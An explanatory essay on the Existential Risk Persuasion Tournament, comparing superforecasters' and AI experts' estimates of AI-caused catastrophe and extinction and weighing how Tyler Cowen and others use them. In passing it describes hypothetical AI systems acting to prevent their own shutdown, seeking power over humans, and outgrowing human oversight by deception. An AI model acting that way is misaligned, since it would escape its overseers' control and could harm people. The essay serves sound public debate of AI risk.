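# Marginal Revolution's use of superforecaster data against AI doom estimates

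## What was the tournament, and what did it find about AI?

Marginal Revolution is an economics blog that Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, economists at George Mason University, have written since 2003. Cowen has argued there against high AI doom estimates, which are probabilities that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster (often called "p(doom)"). Most of these estimates come from people who work on AI or its dangers. One way to check them is to ask people with a good record of forecasting in general, which a research group did on a large scale in 2022.

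The idea of a "superforecaster" comes from Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. He and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting contest set up by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The project recruited thousands of volunteers online and each year called the top 2% "superforecasters", according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Their track record is on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as who will win a foreign election or what gold will cost.

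Tetlock now runs the Forecasting Research Institute with Josh Rosenberg and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023.

### Participants and definitions

The tournament had 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. Domain experts were chosen for their knowledge of a particular risk (AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change). Karger described the recruitment in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute wrote to people in universities, industry and think tanks and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided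 who counted as an expert and in which field. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. In the recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, Tetlock's team had asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to human extinction. They settled on two outcomes. A catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, which is more than 800 million people today. Extinction is a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

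Both definitions count only deaths, so neither would apply if AI systems took control of the world and left people alive. This matters when comparing the tournament's results with other AI doom estimates, many of which cover more than deaths. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* puts the risk from AI over the next century at 10%, but that figure is the chance that humanity loses its long-term potential, which includes outcomes other than extinction.

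Every participant had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024.

### The four stages

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from all the fields mixed together, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other directly. In the last stage each team looked at the other teams' conclusions and could revise once more.

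Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing at every stage, and they produced more than five million words in total. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners got cash. The institute also set money aside to pay bonuses for accuracy on the short-run questions in 2024 and 2030.

The remaining questions, about 2100, had answers 78 years away, too long a wait for a $10 bonus to motivate anyone. For these the institute used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what other well-informed forecasters will say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) sets out the reasoning. An ordinary scoring rule such as the Brier score squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Reciprocal scoring replaces the outcome with the median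 (middle) forecast of another group. If a forecaster predicts that the experts' median will be 5% and it turns out to be 3%, the penalty depends on the two-point gap, and the organisers can calculate it the same day.

Asking forecasters to predict another group's answers is meant to reward honest thought about the world. The argument is that if the other group is careful and accurate, and the two cannot collude, a forecaster's best guide to its answer is their own best guess at the truth. This depends on which group is chosen. As Karger pointed out, someone asked to predict what a random New Yorker thinks about a hard question might do best by answering 50%.

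There is some experimental support for paying forecasters to match superforecasters. Karger and coauthors split 1,500 members of the public into three groups. The first had no reward for accuracy, the second was paid according to the true outcome, and the third was paid for matching superforecasters. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both did better than the first. But those questions resolved quickly, and nobody has shown that the method works for events 80 years away.

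According to Karger, participants gave three answers to each long-run question: their own belief, a prediction of the superforecasters' answer and a prediction of the experts' answer. Only the two predictions earned money. The published headline figures are mainly the unpaid beliefs, so Hadshar's description of the long-run forecasts as "incentivized" is easy to misread.

### The numbers

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These expert figures pool experts from every field. For AI, Hadshar compares the superforecasters with only the AI experts, about 30 people.

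| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

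In percentage points, the two groups were further apart on AI than on any other risk. The AI experts' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was between five and six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction was about eight times as high. The two groups nearly agreed, at about 0.004%, on extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where there is a historical record to start from, so experts did not simply give high numbers for everything.

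The superforecasters gave low estimates of AI risk compared with the experts, but they did not treat AI as a minor danger. They thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, at roughly five times the probability they gave nuclear war.

Other versions of these numbers are in circulation. The figures of 0.5% and 6% for AI extinction are medians from the first stage, before any discussion. The figures of 0.225% and 2% come from a survey after the tournament, which only some participants answered. Karger gives the correct AI extinction medians earlier in the interview, but later gives them as 1% and 6%, which are the medians for extinction from all causes. Hadshar writes that the experts' catastrophe figure is "around four times" the superforecasters', but the ratio in the post's table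 is 5.6.

Hadshar's table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, eight more than took part. Hadshar does not explain the discrepancy, but Rodriguez says in the interview that the expert and superforecaster groups overlapped, so perhaps some people appear in both rows. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Its abstract gives no medians but reports the same pattern, with specialists more pessimistic than generalists, above all about AI in the long run.

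In both groups, the people who best predicted others' answers, as measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower odds of disaster. The median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. This seems to support the sceptics, but I would not rely on it because the top fifth of AI experts was five people.

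The superforecasters as a whole also scored better than the experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their edge may reflect familiarity with each other more than forecasting skill.

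### What the two sides argued

Each team wrote up its members' main arguments, and Hadshar summarises them. Participants disagreed partly about whether advanced enough AI would arrive in time to matter. Doubters said that the scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI systems with more computing power and data, might stop holding, and that past predictions of advanced AI had often been wrong. The more worried participants replied that recent progress had been faster than forecasters expected.

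Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. In the survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour) had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose to 1% and the AI experts' to 6%, still a sixfold difference.

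Much of the remaining debate was about how AI could kill everyone. Sceptics thought the logistics would be very difficult, because millions of people live in very remote places, an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down, and humans would fight back. The worried side pointed to bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible means, and added that an AI might need to succeed only once. The point about remote populations is a good argument against extinction as the tournament defined it, but a weak one against catastrophe, which requires the deaths of one person in ten.

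They also disagreed about motive. Sceptics said that AI systems would have no ill intent, or might look for resources in space. Their opponents answered that a system could do harm without malice. It might act first to prevent its own shutdown, or pursue its goal so hard that it used up what humans need to live.

The groups also disagreed about how people would respond. Sceptics expected regulation to work, expected safety research to keep growing with help from AI, and thought nobody would hand critical systems to a machine that looked risky. The other side expected safety research to fall behind and people to hand over those systems because AI would be much more efficient. Karger thinks this divided the groups more than the pace of progress did. Their economic forecasts fit that view. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100,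 and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

### Four months without agreement

The organisers had expected discussion to bring the groups' views closer together. But according to Avital Morris, writing with the institute, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the questions where they had started furthest apart, such as whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

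The AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%, which roughly halved the gap in percentage points and cut the ratio from twelve to about eight. Karger warns against making much of this, partly because participants had been debating each other, so their forecasts were not independent. Commenters on the institute's announcement also noted that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the experts' median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger's impression is that those who stayed changed their forecasts little.

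Some of the debate was poor. Karger recalls that some experts based their forecasts on Ord's book, superforecasters replied that it was one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion made no further progress. Participants who commented on the announcement complained of slow replies, hasty notes and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous users.

The Forecasting Research Institute created better conditions for agreement in a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which brought together 22 people at the two extremes. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They barely converged, even though they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's judgment, came to understand each other's arguments well. They also did not expect events to settle the matter soon. The answer to the best short-run question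 they could find would, on average, have closed only about one percentage point of the gap by 2030.

In the journal article, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for why participants' views did not converge. Ideal reasoners should have moved closer together after examining the same evidence for four months, but people who look for confirmation of their existing beliefs may not, especially when they won't be proved wrong in their lifetime. As evidence, the article reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

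The second finding suggests a bias. The first is more ambiguous, because someone who expects exponential AI progress would also give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. Karger made much the same point to Rodriguez, saying that it is very hard to tell an exponential from a flat line near the start of a curve.

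## How did Marginal Revolution use the results?

No post by Cowen or Tabarrok about the tournament has turned up. One may have been missed, because the blog publishes several posts a day, many of them just lists of links. Without one, there is no basis for saying that either economist has used the superforecasters' numbers against AI doom estimates. The version of that argument below is a reconstruction. It draws on Cowen's other statements because no comparable ones by Tabarrok have turned up.

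The only Marginal Revolution post known to cite the Forecasting Research Institute is *From the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025), which is about AI's skill at forecasting rather than its dangers. Nate Silver, the election forecaster, had said on Cowen's podcast that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while Cowen had said one to two. The institute announced that results from ForecastBench, its benchmark for AI forecasting, supported Cowen's estimate. The blog repeated the announcement, along with Tetlock's best guess for the date, 2026.

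Cowen has long followed Tetlock's work. According to *Good review of Philip Tetlock's new book*, a post on Jason Kottke's blog, Cowen called Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* one of the few must-read social science books of 2005. The review Kottke linked to summarized the book as finding that experts forecast worse than monkeys throwing darts. Cowen also interviewed Tetlock on his podcast in 2020.

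Within days of the tournament's publication, other people also argued for trusting the superforecasters over the AI experts because they were better at prediction. In *Weekly Links, 07/14/2023* (2023), the technology writer Kevin Kelly recommended an article on predicting AI extinction and remarked that prediction experts worry less than AI experts and "tend to be better predictors". A week later, Wash Park Prophet's *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023) also sided with the superforecasters because of their track record, but still concluded that AI was a real concern and ranked high among the threats.

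### Cowen's own case

Cowen published his fullest statement on AI risk in a March post on the blog, four months before the tournament's results came out. In the post, reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023), he argued that nobody can predict the medium- or long-run effects of a radical new technology, just as nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea what would follow. He therefore recommended responding to predictions of high risk from AI with "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He called extinction a "distant possibility", but said the same of every other future one might imagine.

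Cowen also had a psychological explanation for the high estimates. He argued that it is easy to describe how everything might be destroyed and hard to describe how a complicated society will hold together, so people who keep reasoning about an open future become steadily more pessimistic. The tournament was a rough test of this, since its participants discussed such futures for four months. Both groups' median forecasts of extinction from AI fell. This is only weak evidence against Cowen's explanation, because many experts dropped out and the rest were arguing with sceptics rather than reasoning unchallenged.

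Cowen concluded that the United States should "take the plunge". Americans had enjoyed decades of relative safety without radical technological change, but he thought that period was ending whatever anyone did about AI. The question was whether people would get anything in return for the upheaval. He thought AI could bring large benefits and might help with other existential risks. A pause might hand the lead to China, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation. He also supported work on alignment (making AI systems do what people want) to reduce the risk from AI, and had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme.

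Cowen's doubts predated ChatGPT's success. In a December 2022 talk that New Savanna (2023) excerpted, he was more sceptical than many effective altruists of their "extreme emphasis on existential risk".

During 2023 Cowen began asking the worriers for models. In April he wrote a post titled "Does natural selection favor AIs over humans? Model this!" about a paper that concluded it does. According to New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023), he could not understand why the paper's author found it so forceful. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen then announced an interview on EconTalk, Roberts's economics podcast. According to the interview's summary, he argued that the worriers needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give the state more power over an uncertain risk.

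*Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has excerpts from that interview. Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world was supposed to end. Covid and climate change have such models, and people can examine their assumptions and test them against data. He said 20 years of serious discussion had not produced one for AI.

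One reader of the forum post pointed to a 2022 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith breaks the path to disaster into six steps and multiplies their probabilities to get about a 5% chance by 2070. One step, for example, is whether people will have strong incentives to build AI systems that pursue goals of their own. This is a kind of model, but its inputs are Carlsmith's judgments, so nobody can test it against data in the way Cowen wanted. Another reader had built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first and then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. According to that reader, Cowen thought the simulation was cool but not actual evidence.

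A third reply was that any mathematical model at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge". The phrase comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who warned against claiming to know more about complex systems than anyone can. Cowen had himself appealed to Hayek in March, when he urged readers to let their "inner Hayekian" pull them away from doom scenarios. It seems inconsistent to hold that nobody can foresee these futures and also fault the worriers for not having modelled them. Perhaps Cowen meant only that people who claim to foresee them should show their reasoning.

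In early July 2023, days before the tournament's results came out, Marginal Revolution (2023) welcomed a formal paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on regulating technologies like generative AI. In their model, society learns about the dangers over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly. The blog post listed counterarguments, including the danger that regulation pushes development into forms that are harder to monitor. It also noted that a model should ideally explain the risk of serious damage, whereas this one assumes it and so can't be used to estimate how likely doom is.

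Cowen has since asked for other kinds of evidence. In "Modeling errors in AI doom circles" (2025), he praised a critique of the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, and argued that its authors should have submitted their work to a journal. By September 2026 he was challenging people worried about AI safety to make predictions that others could use to invest. Yglesias replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026) that such people had mostly given him bullish advice, such as to buy Nvidia, and that it had paid off.

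Investments are a good way to test whether someone expects AI to become powerful, but not whether they expect extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the returns. Interest rates might partly reflect fears of extinction, since people who expect to die soon have less reason to save. But Marginal Revolution argued in another July 2023 post that AI would make real interest rates harder to work out.

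### The argument from superforecasters

The tournament gave Cowen estimates from people whose past forecasts had been checked against events, which he had not found in the doom literature. An argument consistent with his views would go like this.

1. Superforecasters have a better forecasting record than domain experts.
2. In the tournament they heard the AI experts' case at length.
3. They still put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at only 0.38%.
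4. So high AI doom estimates deserve little weight.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim about the superforecasters' record, which they earned on short-run questions. The claim that they heard the other side adds less than it seems to, because the AI experts also heard the superforecasters' case, and their final estimate was 3%. Readers will think that whichever group they already trust listened and was rightly unimpressed.

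The conclusion can also be read in two ways. The modest reading is that the evidence does not support confident predictions of doom. The tournament forecasts from both superforecasters and AI experts support this reading well. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, about 87 times the superforecasters' median and 11 times the AI experts'. Alexander sets no deadline, which explains some of the difference, but anyone with an estimate that high still has to explain why both groups' estimates were so much lower.

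The strong reading, that people can ignore the risk, does not follow even if superforecasters are by far the better guide, because higher estimates may still deserve a little weight. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the superforecasters' 0.38% is right and gives a 1% chance to Alexander's 33% instead. Their overall estimate is 0.99 × 0.38% + 0.01 × 33%, or about 0.7%, which is nearly double the superforecasters' figure.

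Cowen's published position is somewhere between the two readings. He writes that the risk "should not impress you very much", which is close to the strong reading, but he has also paid people to work on reducing it.

### What the superforecasters' other answers imply

Taken at face value, a 0.38% risk of extinction is large. The world has about 8 billion people, so a 0.38% chance of killing nearly all of them comes to about 30 million expected deaths, or about 390,000 for each year between the tournament and 2100. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe, including extinction, which leaves about 1.75% for catastrophes short of extinction. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, which adds at least 14 million expected deaths.

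Expected deaths are an average over possible outcomes, and according to these forecasts it is overwhelmingly likely that no AI catastrophe will happen. Some people doubt that anyone should plan around averages when the probabilities are tiny, but 0.38% is about one in 260, which is much higher than the lifetime cancer risk of one in 10,000 that the US Environmental Protection Agency generally aims not to exceed when it cleans up contaminated sites.

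The superforecasters' answers also depended heavily on whether advanced AI arrives. In the survey after the tournament, their median estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Part of their optimism therefore came from doubt that it would arrive by then. For a reader who trusts the superforecasters completely but expects it well before 2070, a better starting estimate is closer to 1%.

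The superforecasters' numbers do not fit together very well either. Their median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, which suggests they thought one more likely than not by 2070. If the chance of advanced AI by 2070 is at least 50%, and the chance of extinction in that case is 1%, the overall chance of extinction must be at least 0.5%. They gave 0.38% in the tournament and 0.225% afterwards. Individual forecasters may still have been consistent, because the two questions defined advanced AI differently and medians from separate questions need not describe the same person's beliefs. But the mismatch is a reason not to rely on the exact figure, and it suggests that the figure is too low.

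The tournament also asked participants how they would divide extra money among the risks to reduce them. On most of these questions, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share. This makes it hard to use their forecasts as a reason to do nothing about AI, since it would be odd to trust their probabilities but dismiss their views on how to respond.

Cowen could still be right to oppose a slowdown. A large expected loss justifies a policy only if the policy would reduce that loss without sacrificing too much, and he doubts that a slowdown would. He might accept every number above and still want to fund alignment research and continue developing AI. But his case would then depend on his arguments about China, regulators and the benefits of AI, and the low odds would add little support.

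### The "safe uncertainty fallacy"

Alexander replied to Cowen's March essay with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander accused Cowen of this and looked for a better version of the argument.

Perhaps Cowen meant that things almost never wipe out humanity, so people should start with a very low estimate and keep it unless they have strong evidence. Alexander answered that if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, its novelty would not be a reason to relax. It is also unclear which past cases to count. Humanity has survived a hundred or so major inventions, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander argued that each time an early human species gave rise to a more intelligent one, the successor wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a risk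 near 100%. Cowen had not explained why inventions were the better comparison.

Alexander suggested that Cowen might instead have meant that extinction must be unlikely because it is only one of very many possibilities. By that reasoning, anyone could lower a probability by listing more alternatives. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in search of uranium, but listing more harmless motives does not make their ship safer. Alexander also considered the idea that an unproven danger counts as zero. He compared it to early 2020, when doctors took the lack of studies on human-to-human spread of the new coronavirus as evidence that it did not spread between people.

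The charge is partly unfair. The words "therefore, it'll be fine" are Alexander's, not Cowen's. Alexander also cut the part of the essay that leads up to "we should take the plunge", where Cowen argues that stability is ending anyway and that AI at least offers something in return. That argument about how to choose under uncertainty may be a bad one, but it does not treat ignorance as evidence of safety.

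Still, the charge has some force, because in the same essay Cowen predicted that the good from AI would "considerably outweigh the bad". That is a forecast about the long-run effects of a radical technology, which he said nobody could make. His examples of fire and printing have a similar problem. Both turned out well on the whole, but people could look back and say so only because they had survived them.

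Alexander's own rule, that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a probability of 50%, is also weak because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. "AI kills everyone or it doesn't" gives 50%, while "AI kills everyone, rules over them or serves them" gives a third. The rule does work for a nonsense question such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". Alexander had made the same objection to Cowen's long list of futures. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten called the wider problem "null hypothesis football", in which one side assumes no risk until someone proves danger and the other assumes danger until someone proves safety.

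### Can an agnostic cite 0.38%?

If nobody can predict the long-run effects of AI, then the superforecasters' 0.38% is no more informative than Alexander's 33%. Cowen's essay makes the difficulty worse, because he allows that people can forecast the short run "albeit imperfectly". Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-run questions, but these forecasts are for 2100, and he thinks nobody has any skill at predicting that far ahead.

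Cowen's demand for models raises the same problem. The superforecasters gave reasons for their forecasts, and the tournament's results have now passed peer review, which meets one of his standards. But nobody in the tournament had to model how humanity survives AI development. If Cowen will not accept a worrier's estimate of 10% without a model, he should not accept a superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% without one either.

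Small probabilities like these may also be imprecise. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, when researchers asked the general public about extinction, estimates were about a million times lower if people answered in odds (one in some number) instead of percentages. Superforecasters have far more practice with probabilities and would surely be steadier. But they can rarely check a forecast of well under 1%, since it takes hundreds of similar questions to tell 0.4% from 2%.

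Cowen's best reply is that he can cite the 0.38% figure without believing it. If people can forecast the distant future, the forecasters with the best records deserve the most attention, and their estimate is 0.38%. If people cannot, the 33% estimate is unsupported too. Confidence in doom is hard to justify in both cases, so Cowen does not have to decide whether such forecasting is possible.

This is a good argument for the modest conclusion, but it does not support the strong one. If long-run forecasting works, the risk of extinction is about one in 260, and the people who produced that figure would spend money to reduce it. If it does not work, nobody knows the risk, and Cowen is no more justified in calling it small than Alexander is in calling it large.

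## Should superforecasters be trusted over AI experts here?

One reason to give the superforecasters' 0.38% more weight than the AI experts' 3% is their good record of forecasting world events. But neither group has a record on anything like human extinction, so the choice between them depends on how far skill at one kind of question carries over to another.

### The case for superforecasters

The people the Good Judgment Project identified as superforecasters have stayed accurate on short-run questions, so luck can't explain their results. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger says the project showed that ordinary people forecast as well as experts, or maybe better, in some domains.

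Some of this skill should help with AI too. Whether AI will kill everyone is partly a question about politics and war, because people would presumably fight back. Superforecasters probably know more than most AI researchers about how governments and armies would respond. They also have less at stake than people who have built careers on the dangers of AI.

The tournament itself provided some evidence, since the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower odds of disaster. The median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3% among the top fifth of AI experts on this measure, compared with 12% among all the AI experts. Hadshar notes that people who do well on this measure also tend to do well on short-run questions, though nobody knows whether they also do well on long-run ones.

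Another possible explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of AI extinction was 0.38%, so someone who puts it at 0.3% and guesses that superforecasters agree will score well, while someone at 20% who makes the same assumption will score badly, whether or not 20% is right. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, which fits this explanation. The scores may therefore partly measure how typical a person's views were.

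### The Carlsmith review

A separate panel provides better evidence. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report on AI systems that seek power. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, paid for the review. The panel included some superforecasters whom Good Judgment labelled AI experts. All the panelists first answered alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, and gave their final forecasts in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4.

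Each step in Carlsmith's argument assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
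| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three steps, which are mostly about technology and the incentives to build it, multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three steps, theirs multiply to 0.5% and Carlsmith's to 25%. Their overall figure was lower than Carlsmith's mainly because they doubted that such AI would do so much damage or that people would fail to contain it. On those questions, a generalist's judgment may be worth as much as an AI researcher's.

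The last step is different because it is largely a question of ethics, as Carlsmith points out. Being good at forecasting elections does not help much in deciding whether permanent loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

The panel's estimates are not fully consistent. Multiplying its six medians gives 0.2%, while its direct estimate was 1%. It also gave only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, half its figure for the first step, though the definitions differ. The panel estimated that if such AI did arrive by 2070, the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2200 from losing control of it would be 6%. The panel is also not a fully independent check on the tournament, since both drew on the same small community and may have shared members.

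Carlsmith became somewhat less worried because the superforecasters gave lower estimates than his. He reasoned that if higher estimates would have made him more confident, lower ones should make him less so. He didn't change his view much, because he found their written arguments mostly unpersuasive and had already assumed that many thoughtful people would be less worried than he was.

### Did superforecasters really beat the experts?

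The best-known comparison is with US intelligence analysts, but it combined the two groups' forecasts in different ways. The Good Judgment Project used its own algorithm to combine its forecasters' answers. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market with few traders, where the price of bets on an outcome serves as the forecast. When amateurs also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts.

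Tying with experts on their own subject is still impressive for amateurs, but it is no reason to set the experts' views aside.

The tournament avoided this problem by reporting medians for both groups. On the short-run questions that have resolved so far, the two were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

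### From one year to eighty

Even if one group clearly did better on one-year questions, it might not do better on questions about 2100. Tetlock has been pessimistic about forecasts more than a few years ahead. Karger adds that most research on forecasting uses questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, whereas tournament participants had to choose between numbers like 0.1% and 1%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge in the journal article that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

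The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They call the tournament the best exercise of its kind, but argue that nobody can justify any of its estimates of AI extinction risk to a sceptic.

Forecasters can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does with accidents, or by calculating it from a theory. Astronomers can do both for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to work out how often a huge one should occur. No such theory exists for AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor find all the proposed comparisons useless. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, for example, are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

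The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who is excellent at predicting elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this, because skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting alien landings.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Their scores on everyday questions would be nearly identical. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for us to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead.

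Those enormous numbers apply only if the two people answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, as tournament participants mostly did on the main risks, luck on the ordinary questions cancels out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. Nobody has answered anywhere near that many, so the conclusion still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. One of their reasons is that the logarithmic scoring rule penalizes a forecaster without limit for giving 0% to something that then happens, so it is safer to aim high. This is less convincing, because the rule does not reward exaggeration. A forecaster torn equally between 1% and one in a million gets the best expected score by answering about 0.5%, the average of the two. The tournament also did not score its forecasts for 2100 this way.

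Narayanan and Kapoor's critique applies to both superforecasters and AI experts, so it gives no reason to prefer the experts. They don't object to such forecasts as research, but they think a government needs a better justification before it restricts, for example, the open release of AI models. Karger responds to sceptics that policymakers rely on forecasts anyway, usually without stating them. This is also true of a government that decides to do nothing about AI.

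The experts might still have an edge if the future depends mainly on recent developments. Karger says, roughly, that superforecasters have proved themselves in ordinary times, but that experts at the frontier may be the better guide if AI is changing so fast that only they understand it.

### How hard did people think about AI?

Several participants were unimpressed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who expected AI to matter more than most of the others did, complained that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions and that it produced little after the first couple of weeks. Many superforecasters took recent AI progress for another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. One thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey helped by pointing this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer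 scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of causation.

One participant had a teammate who said that extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Another saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which makes no sense. Sceptics complained too, and one found that most of the worried participants had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning.

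A few absurd answers hardly affect a median, so the stories about individuals matter less than McCluskey's report that superforecasters as a group were dismissing AI as hype. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, thought some were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". But he believes no earlier study got as much effort from experts and superforecasters, and points out that critics can always ask for more hours.

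More time on the question might not have changed the superforecasters' estimates much. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the institute's later debate, in which nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on AI alone and hardly changed their estimate. The tournament also closed a month before ChatGPT came out, but the Carlsmith reviewers finished six months after its release and still put the risk at 1%.

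### Were the experts biased?

In the tournament, 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement consider AI one of the greatest dangers. These figures cover experts in every field, but they suggest that the organisers recruited an unusually worried group. Karger admits that the experts were younger and had closer ties to the movement than most people would expect.

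People who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers. Self-selection could also make superforecasters look less worried than they should, since a forecaster who came to think AI would probably kill everyone might well give up forecasting to work on the problem.

Other kinds of selection worked in the opposite direction. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. Some of the most worried experts may also have stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the dangers. If so, the tournament made the two groups look more alike than they are.

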